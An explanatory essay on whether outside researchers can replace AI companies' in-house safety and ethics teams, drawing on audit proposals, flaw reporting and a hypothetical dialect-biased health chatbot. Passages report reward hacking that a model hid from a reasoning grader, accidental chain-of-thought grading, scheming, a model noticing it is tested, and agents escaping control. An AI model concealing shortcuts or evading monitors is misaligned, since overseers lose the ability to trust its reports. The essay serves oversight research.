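# Whether outside research can replace in-house safety and ethics teams at AI companies

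## What reviewing an AI system involves, and who does it

Companies that develop large AI models employ staff to look for harm, bias and danger in their own systems, which is called in-house review. External research is the study of these systems by people the developer does not employ: academics, nonprofits, journalists, volunteers and government institutes. The balance between the two has been shifting. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026 as its head of safety left. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) called these changes the latest in a long line of such exits and team closures. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin examining its models and safeguards from within the company.

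Whether outside research can replace in-house teams depends on the task. Reviewing an AI system involves five: finding a problem, judging how serious it is, deciding whether to release the system anyway, fixing the problem, and watching for its return. Each requires different information and powers, so a person well placed to do one may be unable to do another.

In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from launching a chatbot that answers health questions. Nobody there has noticed that it gives worse advice to people who write in African American English than to those who ask the same question in standard American English.

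### One fault, five tasks

Once the chatbot is public, anyone can test for the fault by asking the same question in both dialects and comparing the answers. This requires only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The comparison is a simple evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Red-teaming is a more hostile kind of evaluation, in which testers act as attackers and look for inputs that make the system misbehave.

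*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) reports an evaluation close to the one the chatbot needs. The researchers had a language model retell 1,000 cases from a set of medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who speaks through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models, which anyone can download and run, got 36.5% of the cases wrong in the clinical voice and 46.2% in the patients' voices. In one case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations", while a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the patient's wording, eight of eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, a disease that visual hallucinations help to define. The experiment can't show that dialect caused the errors, because the retellings also differ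 in length and added detail, and none of them is strictly a dialect. But the three university researchers were able to find the gap without any developer's cooperation.

Three weeks before a company launches a chatbot, outsiders see only what the developer shares. Often that has been a single checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Until recently, outside testers often got the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Employees can also test earlier checkpoints and test the system's parts separately. Testing the parts separately matters if the chatbot searches a library of medical documents before it answers, because the search may be the step that fails when a question is written in dialect. Someone who sees only the finished answer can't tell whether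 the chatbot found the wrong documents or misread the right ones. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) describes a test of the search step alone, using 4,999 health questions and three dialect versions of each.

If someone does find the gap, judging how serious it is depends partly on medical knowledge, and outsiders may know more about medicine than the company does. A doctor can tell a harmless variation from a missed emergency. Doctors also supply a baseline. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models with clinicians and finds that the models change their treatment recommendations more in response to gender and language style when the clinical content stays the same. Speakers of the dialect can explain how they would understand an answer. The rest of the judgement needs figures that only the company holds, such as how many users ask about their health and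 how many of them write in the dialect. Even so, Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave this judgement to the company. Developers have a limited ability to foresee what their systems will do once released, and they compete on speed and market position, which gives them a motive to think a problem is small.

The company's management decides whether to release a system, unless a law gives some authority a say. This limits in-house reviewers as much as outside ones. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes Sanna Ali's interviews with 25 tech employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible-AI initiatives. She found that product teams often called ethics staff in close to the launch date, ethics staff could not insist on a review, and managers sometimes refused to delay a launch for a fix. The sample is small and three years old. Still,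 the chatbot's fairness lead could easily know about the dialect gap in week one and see the launch go ahead anyway in week three.

Outsiders can inform the decision when the company lets them. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. The company may also publish a system card at launch, a document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. Again, the company largely decides whether to include the dialect gap.

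Fixing a chatbot's fault requires finding its cause, which may lie in training. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores candidate answers so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less accurately on African American English, by 4% on average, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in dialect. If the fault comes from training, only someone who can change the training can remove its cause.

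Outsiders can get surprisingly far in designing a fix, though. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models all preferred to continue dialect text in standard English, and that adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran shifted this preference more than rewording the prompt or light retraining did. Singh and colleagues tried simpler methods. Telling a model to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed 14% of the gap. Having the model first rewrite the patient's story as a clinical note, and then answer from the note, cut the gap from 9.8 percentage points of accuracy to 4.7. The rewriting also invents plausible details, which is a problem in a medical product, so someone at the company would have to test the fix inside the real chatbot before installing it. At this stage, the company mainly wants outsiders to give it time. The principles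 that OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026, for example, include a period to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

A repaired fault can come back with the next update. An outsider with public access can check for this nearly as well as an employee, by running the same pairs of questions against the chatbot every week at little cost. But the outsider isn't told when a new version is coming, and can't see the conversations in which real patients got poor advice. In practice, few outside testers repeat their tests this way. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessments were one-off snapshots, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving assessors access to reassess them. A published test also becomes less reliable over time, because its questions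 can leak into the training data of later models.

### The reviewers

Company ethics and fairness teams, which have names such as "Trust and Safety" or "Responsible AI", look for problems in training data, develop ways to make models fairer, and check whether a model's workings are clear enough for its intended use. Alignment and dangerous-capability teams check whether a model does what its developers intend and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, describes a typical two-stage routine in which internal staff assess what a model can do, then how well its safeguards work. A chatbot that passes both stages could still give bad advice in one dialect.

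Academics have the freest choice of subject among outside researchers, and they did most of the dialect research described above. Most work with open models or with the access that any customer has. A few specialist organisations get more access. METR, a nonprofit, is known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw written reasoning and a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no payment for this work and has tested some models, including DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement.

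Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and sabotage. In October 2026 it found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors, but it had less confidence in this result because the model had become much more likely to remark that it might be being tested. Transluce, another nonprofit, has agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce). The government institutes, UK AISI and US CAISI, do similar technical testing.

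Other outsiders compare whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Few of these exercises are audits. In an audit, a reviewer checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a judgement. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

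Journalists and volunteers usually have the least access and the fewest obligations. A reporter can investigate the company as well as the model. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement would have struggled to publish that story. Volunteers try to break models in their spare time, post what they find and send reports to public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database. Professionals use these catalogues too. Brundage and colleagues went through 300 recent entries to see whether their own list of risks had missed anything.

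### Two fields that grew up apart

Fairness work and catastrophic-risk work have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later recast such concerns as engineering problems, such as how to supervise a system on work that people can't easily check. Ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system is harmful, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective and use benchmarks and red-teaming, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask which existing inequality the system reproduces and who had a say in its design.

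The two groups don't mix much. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers, and it placed 95.4% of them under "disengagement" from the tensions between the fields. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since most papers in any field don't discuss neighbouring fields. The separation is also less sharp than these figures suggest. About half of the researchers with two or more papers in Roytburg and Miller's data had work that matched keywords from both fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

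METR, Apollo Research and Transluce concentrate on autonomy, deception and loss of control. If a company closed its fairness team and invited all three to test its systems, it would have more outside testing than before, but probably nobody looking for the dialect gap.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call one thing a substitute for another if it can replace it, as a bus can replace a car, and a complement if it makes the other more valuable, as petrol does for a car. If external research is a substitute for in-house review, a company that cuts its review staff loses little as long as outsiders take over the work. If it is a complement, the cut also makes the outsiders' work less valuable.

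Whether outside research can replace an in-house team may depend on the task. An academic who finds the dialect gap after launch substitutes for a fairness team in detecting it, though later than the team could have. But the finding helps patients only if someone at the company reads it, traces the cause and changes the product, so the academic's work complements in-house work in fixing the problem. Transluce's pilot is also a complement, because it reviews OpenAI's own evaluations.

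Institutions with quite different interests describe outside assessment as a complement to internal work. The Frontier Model Forum writes that third-party assessments can "complement and support" the work of internal teams, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents them as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Developers have an obvious reason to want outsiders in a supporting role. But Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists now, also write that auditing complements internal safety work and does not replace it.

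People disagree about who should hold the access and the authority. Ali would strengthen in-house review by giving ethics staff formal powers and making reviews compulsory from the start of product development. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies' reviews of themselves and want independent auditors with deep access to confidential information, backed by real standards and strong incentives to meet them. Apollo Research holds that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, and would place outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that OpenAI's version of this falls far short of what the company promised. A more sceptical position is that no reviewer, internal or external, will delay a launch for long while competitors are releasing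 products, unless the law requires the company to act on the reviewer's findings.

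## The case for review by the company's own staff

Supporters of stronger in-house review point to four advantages employees have over outsiders. Employees see data, design choices and plans that the company never publishes. They can also start work before the engineers have settled the design, talk to the engineers and executives who make the decisions, and fix the problems they find.

Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru* argues that ethics staff are sometimes the only check on how technology companies use AI, because the companies build their systems on private data and often let only employees examine them. The think tank published the article in December 2020, prompted by Gebru's departure from Google shortly before. Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on large language models. (Google said she had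 resigned, which she disputed.) Her departure is awkward for an argument that relies on insiders, and Brookings concedes that their power to hold a company to account is "hardly guaranteed".

### What employees know, and when

The article's main example is research on whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards more extreme political videos. From outside the company, researchers could study what YouTube typically recommends, but not how a person's viewing history changes the recommendations or how often people follow them. They also could not change the algorithm to see what happened. Without YouTube's data, these questions are nearly impossible to answer, though Brookings admits they are hard even with it.

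Employees can also study the stages of a model's training separately. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text (pretraining), then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a team at Google DeepMind took a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on Gemini's own mix of examples. Most of the properties that matter for safety seemed to come from pretraining and SFT rather than reinforcement learning, which surprised the team. The result may not hold for other models. Someone testing only the finished Gemini could not have separated the effects of each stage.

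One of the Brookings article's arguments about access was that leading models cost millions of dollars to train, which put them out of reach for most outside researchers. That argument has weakened since 2020, because researchers can now download capable open models and pay to query the best closed ones. They still can't get the closed models' training data or early versions.

Employees can also act earlier. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outsiders tend to examine a system after launch, when it has already harmed people. Staff who review a product during development can recommend changing the design or dropping the product. For the health chatbot, someone has to choose the documents it searches and the people who rate its practice answers. A reviewer could influence both choices six months before launch, but by three weeks before, the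 company has probably made them, and reversing either would delay the launch.

The claim that companies listen more to insiders than to outside critics is less well supported. The Brookings article says that outsiders collect what data they can and publish a criticism, and the company then disputes their methods without mentioning that better methods would need its cooperation. It concludes that companies generally dismiss outside critics, and so need in-house ethics researchers with access to both their databases and top executives. But it examines only one such dispute in detail, and YouTube, the company involved, later changed its algorithm to favour more authoritative sources. Gebru's research with Joy Buolamwini is another counterexample. It showed that commercial facial-analysis systems had very different error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues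 class that study as an external audit, and Brookings credits the pair's work with prompting moratoriums on facial recognition.

A narrower version of the claim holds. An employee who needs missing data can ask the engineer who has it, without first having to win a public argument about methods. In-house research can also become routine practice. Google says that model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose and performance, spread through the company and the industry after its staff proposed them in 2019. It also says that a later catalogue of harms by its researchers informed its pre-launch checks. This is the company's own account, and filling in a new form is a much smaller burden than postponing a product. The tech employees Sanna Ali interviewed could also talk to colleagues, but some of their managers still refused to delay a launch.

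### An internal audit, step by step

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, including Gebru, turned these advantages into a procedure. They call it an internal audit because employees do the checking, using principles that the company itself has declared. Each of its five stages produces documents. They illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One is a photo-booth company that wants a camera triggered by smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

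In the first stage, scoping, the auditors hardly examine the system itself. They read the product plan, confirm which principles apply, and look at how similar products have been used. They then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment of whom the product might harm and how severely. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. Even this internal procedure therefore needs some outsiders. For example, the health chatbot's developers might write in the plan only that the product is for the general public. Before there was a chatbot to test, a reviewer who speaks African American English could ask whether anyone had considered people who write as she does.

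In the next stage, mapping, the auditors find out who is building each part of the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the smile camera, the list includes failing to photograph people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The interviews matter because decisions that are each reasonable can produce a bad result together. The engineer in charge of the chatbot's search might mention that the team tuned it on questions written by colleagues. Someone else might mention that all the raters prefer formal English. Neither would necessarily think of this as a fairness problem or write it down. After hearing both, the auditors could add to their list the case where a patient describes an emergency in dialect, the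 search returns a page about a minor complaint, and the chatbot recommends rest.

In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the project's documents and check them against a list of what should exist. They look for model cards and datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected and whom it covers. The datasheet for the smile camera's photographs shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Raji and colleagues warn that documents may be scattered across teams or missing. Internal auditors can sometimes write the missing documents themselves or make the product team write them. If the chatbot's datasheet didn't mention dialect, they could ask for a count by dialect.

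Testing, the part most like an outside evaluation, comes only fourth. The auditors try inputs designed to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk as high, medium or low by likelihood and severity. For the chatbot, they would ask the same questions in both dialects. A university researcher could do this too, but the auditors would already have reason to suspect the search and the raters.

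In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles they started from and write a repair plan with the engineers. The smile camera might need more varied training photographs and a screen asking for permission. The child-abuse tool is a harder case, and the company might have to suspend or cancel it. Somebody also has to decide how small a gap between groups is acceptable, which Raji and colleagues leave open. If the chatbot's engineers try rewriting each question in standard English before the search, the auditors can rerun the tests on the new version. If the rewriting adds symptoms that weren't in the question, the engineers can try something else. An outsider who proposes the same fix may have to wait for the next release to learn whether the company tried it. The auditors finish with a summary report and a design history file, a type of record borrowed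 from the medical device industry that lets later readers reconstruct the main decisions.

The paper describes what a careful internal audit would contain, but it doesn't test whether one works, since the company and both clients are fictional. The procedure also doesn't let auditors stop a launch; they present their findings to the leadership, which decides. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that an audit can become a way to manage its reputation. They note that internal auditing has controlled risk effectively in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, but as one part of a larger system of required checks. They expect outside auditors to use the documents that internal auditors produce.

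### A finding from inside a training run

In October 2026, Google published something that an outsider would have had little chance of finding. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so what the model wrote there could affect its score (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can be hard to spot in the finished work. OpenAI considers it impractical for a person to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. Checking the reasoning is often quicker, because models tend to mention the shortcut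 there. But if a model loses points for what it writes in its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Over the course of Google's run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

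Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The comparison doesn't show that this pressure also caused the extra hacking, which may have had other causes. This was also a small run, and no outsider has the data to check Google's figures.

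An outsider would have seen nothing, because the run was not part of any production model. Even if Google had released the result, someone with black-box access would have seen only the answers. A tester who could also read the reasoning would have found relatively little talk of cheating, and could easily have mistaken that for good behaviour. A more careful tester might have compared the reasoning with the solutions and discovered that over a third of the shortcuts went unmentioned. That would have been a valuable finding, but to learn that the share had tripled, and why, the tester would also have needed the early checkpoints, a record of what the grader could see, and the comparison run.

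Inside access makes such a discovery possible, but employees can also fail to notice that a grader has access to a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes one case ("CoT" means chain of thought, and "RL" means reinforcement learning). OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning and had shown that the practice could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. It still graded reasoning during some of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and learned of this only after releasing them, when a new automated system scanned its past runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the scoring system and affected three models before anyone noticed.

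### Whether publication could give outsiders the same knowledge

One objection is that outsiders lack this knowledge only because companies keep it to themselves. Google published its figures, and now anyone can read them. If companies routinely published their training records, test results and design documents, outsiders might be able to do most of what employees do.

OpenAI's accident is a partial test of this, because the company shared a draft of its account with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI argued that the grading had probably done little harm, since the graders' scores barely changed when they could see the reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused him. When he said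 that crucial information was missing, OpenAI's staff added answers to his most important questions. So publication can tell outside readers a lot, particularly when they can respond to the company.

The reviewer needed to know how much training there had been, because even a tiny influence on the scores could change a model if the training run was large enough. OpenAI withheld the figure as commercially sensitive. A company could disclose such a figure under a confidentiality agreement, or a law could require it to.

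Tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and may never write down, is harder to hand over. The Redwood Research reviewer worried that a model might have learned to stop mentioning harmful goals in the rare cases where it had them. OpenAI's staff told him they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. He supposed that they, or models working for them, might have read enough of the transcripts to notice if it had happened. Publishing every transcript would not give a newcomer the same sense of what is normal for that model. The chatbot's search engineer also has this kind of knowledge. She can explain how her team chose its test questions, but only if someone thinks to ask her, and an outsider working from published documents might not know she exists.

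Publication also tends to come late. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google released its safety document for the model weeks after the model. Anthropic (2025) finished its pilot report on sabotage risk on 26 October, using evidence gathered up to 20 August, and removed some passages from the public version. Companies could publish faster, but to give outsiders the same chance as employees to change a design, they would have to publish plans for unannounced products while engineers were still revising them, and competitors could read those plans too.

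## The case for review by outside researchers

Employees know more about a company's systems than outsiders do, but they share its assumptions and depend on its success. Supporters of outside review think a lack of independence is harder to fix than a lack of access. A company can show outsiders its training records under a confidentiality agreement, but it can't make its own staff independent.

Brundage and colleagues argue for more outside review in their proposal for auditing the most advanced developers. Their paper has 48 authors, including some from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people asking for this review would also carry it out.

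### Two limits of internal review

One limit is the developer's foresight, and Brundage and colleagues think groupthink can weaken it. People in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together, until failure becomes hard to mention. Outsiders haven't spent two years on the product, and they may know things that nobody at the company knows. The health chatbot's engineers could all be careful and still never think of dialect, because the way they speak has never caused them trouble with a machine.

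The other limit is the company's incentives. According to Brundage and colleagues, commercial competition pressures safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

A company can anticipate more problems by hiring more varied staff or inviting experts in, as Raji and colleagues recommend for internal audits. Hiring does much less to change reviewers' incentives, since new reviewers work for the same company as the old ones. Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, particularly if the company chooses and pays them, but their jobs don't usually depend on one product launch.

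The argument that outsiders catch what employees miss is stronger than the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by government institutes that led developers to fix problems before release. These tests show that outsiders can find problems in time, but the companies' own staff might have found the same ones soon afterward.

### What different audits can establish

An outside review may consist of three weeks of queries or several years of inspections, and a reader of the final report needs to know which. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each successive level.

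| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in whatever they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
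| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

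OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning and discovered the mistake only after release. The case is a useful test of the scheme. Level 1 auditors would have asked how OpenAI trained the models and would probably have received a written statement, signed in good faith, that its policy forbade grading the reasoning. Level 2 auditors would have looked at a sample of the training logs. They could have caught the mistake if the sample had included an affected run and they had thought to check what the grader could see. Level 3 auditors would have had detailed logs for all the models, and years to study them. Level 4 would have added little, because nobody was hiding anything.

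Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. An accurate audit of a developer's best-known product may still mislead, because the company may be using a more dangerous model internally. The audited product can also change. If the chatbot's maker replaced its library of medical documents a week after the audit, the same model might give different advice.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice, so the strongest claims for outside auditing rested on higher-level audits that nobody had yet carried out. They acknowledged that some other industries wouldn't call level 1 an audit. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that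 year, if large investments began soon.

### Following one flaw report

Auditors visit a few large companies, but the public uses AI systems for many purposes. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimated that general-purpose systems had reached about a billion people in tens of languages. Longpre praised the companies' testing teams but doubted that they included a fluent speaker of every language. Some people worry about children who use chatbots as companions, others about hacking or deepfakes, and a lawyer or a doctor may notice errors that an engineer would not.

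Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, was presenting a paper he had written with 33 co-authors. He said that people who find a flaw in an AI system now tend to email a single company, post the flaw on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they don't know whom to tell. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that receive the reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it concerns. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains how these would fit together.

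Suppose the health chatbot is now public, and a nurse who speaks African American English sees it tell her cousin to rest when his symptoms mean he needs an ambulance. She asks again in standard English, and it tells her to call an ambulance. Before she tests further, she reads the company's rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do. The company has promised not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence they broke these rules.

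The form has a field for how often the flaw occurs, so one bad answer isn't enough. The nurse invents 200 emergencies, writes each in both dialects, and finds that the chatbot gives less urgent advice to the dialect version 24 times and to the standard version 3 times. She adds the name of the system, the times of her tests, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, and the company policy it violates. She also chooses tags that help engineers judge how urgent it is. She can report anonymously and still answer the company's questions later.

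She sends the report to the shared centre, which Longpre and Appel call a Disclosure Coordination Center. Its staff notice that the chatbot runs on a model from a different developer. Because flaws often carry over between similar systems, the staff forward the report to the chatbot's maker, the model's developer and other companies that sell health products built on such models. The chatbot's engineers reproduce the fault and trace most of it to its document search. The model's developer finds a smaller gap in the model itself. If either company needs more time, it can ask the centre to delay publication. When the delay ends, the centre publishes the report.

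If the nurse had emailed only the chatbot's maker, the other companies would have learned nothing. Even so, Longpre calls in-house and outside testing complementary. His proposal would give a company's reviewers more work, and a company that had cut its fairness team might have nobody to receive the report.

Software companies have worked in a similar way for years. Many pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, and Longpre said that Google alone had paid out $12 million in the previous year. Longpre and Appel note that companies with bounties for their AI systems often accept only reports of security flaws. The nurse would probably earn nothing, because bad advice in one dialect is not a security flaw. When Longpre gave his talk in April 2025, he and his colleagues had not yet built the reporting system.

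### Protection for the person who reports

Without the company's promise, the nurse would be taking a risk. Terms of service often forbid what testing requires, such as collecting answers automatically or trying to get the model to produce harmful ones. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

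The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a safe harbour with a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts for testing. The protection should apply even when the research exposes the company to criticism, but researchers must respect users' privacy and avoid causing harm. To keep criminals from claiming the protection, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or it could explain each suspension and hear appeals.

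The lack of protection may also influence what people study. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers who fear a ban may choose a tamer subject, such as offensive text instead of offensive images, and that people with friends at a company seem to get access more easily. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which can show how fear of a ban might distort research but not how often it does.

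Companies have been slow to offer such protection. In July 2023, leading developers pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, over 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven leading developers checked offered comprehensive protection.

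In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else sues. These promises can cover only systems the organisation owns or controls. If the chatbot's maker adopted the safe harbour but the model's developer did not, the developer could still sue the nurse or ban her from its services. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say whether Anthropic or any other AI developer has adopted the terms.

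American law leaves a similar gap. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which takes some members five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to agree on timing with it before they publish a vulnerability.

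### Specialists shared between companies

A nurse can notice that a model misunderstands a dialect, but finding some faults takes specialists whom a single developer has little reason to employ. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A system that schemed well would pass tests of the finished model, so Apollo wants outsiders to study the training run too.

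Detecting scheming probably takes different skills from building models, and it does little for sales. A model with hidden aims might still work well as a product, so the product team would have no reason to look for them. Apollo has the impression that alignment staff are already rushed while a model is in development. Each developer may therefore be slow to build a large team to detect scheming. An outside organisation can hire one team of specialists to examine several developers' models.

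Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. It also says that the arrangement works only if outside assessments become the norm, because specialists who work with a single cooperative developer aren't sharing their expertise with anyone else. It adds that even an evaluator with perfect access couldn't be sure how to test for a scheming model, since nobody has yet seen one emerge in real use. Apollo makes these substantial concessions even though it is proposing to carry out the assessments itself and so has an interest in the answer.

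METR's *Why donate?* lists a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies could escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The four are unlikely to let a competitor's safety team do this, so comparing companies may be the part of review that in-house teams cannot replace. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors who work with several developers can pass on good practice from one to another.

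A team of specialists shared among companies can also make the same mistake at every one. Brundage and colleagues address this at their highest level of assurance, where several independent teams check the same company.

### People and money

Outside review on this scale would need many skilled people, and companies hire most of them. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that industry recruited nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In the life sciences, the share was roughly 30% to 40% over the same period. Companies' hiring of AI faculty from American computer science departments had also grown eightfold since 2006.

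Industry's share of new AI PhDs may have stopped growing. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives industry 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, and academia 31.59%. It says that industry's share has stayed flat since 2022 and that all the growth in numbers went to academia. These claims can't both be exactly right, since with a flat share industry would have gained too, but neither suggests that universities are still losing ground. A PhD who joins a company may work on safety there, but the figures don't show how many do, or how many join nonprofits such as METR.

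Funding for the best-known evaluators has grown quickly. In 2024, METR received about $17 million through a joint project with the research organisation RAND (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months (METR, *Updates*). At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $71 million would pay for about 120 to 240 level 1 audits. But if a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, the same money would cover five companies for less than three years. METR also plans to spend it on other work, including research on what AI agents can do on their own and investigations of incidents.

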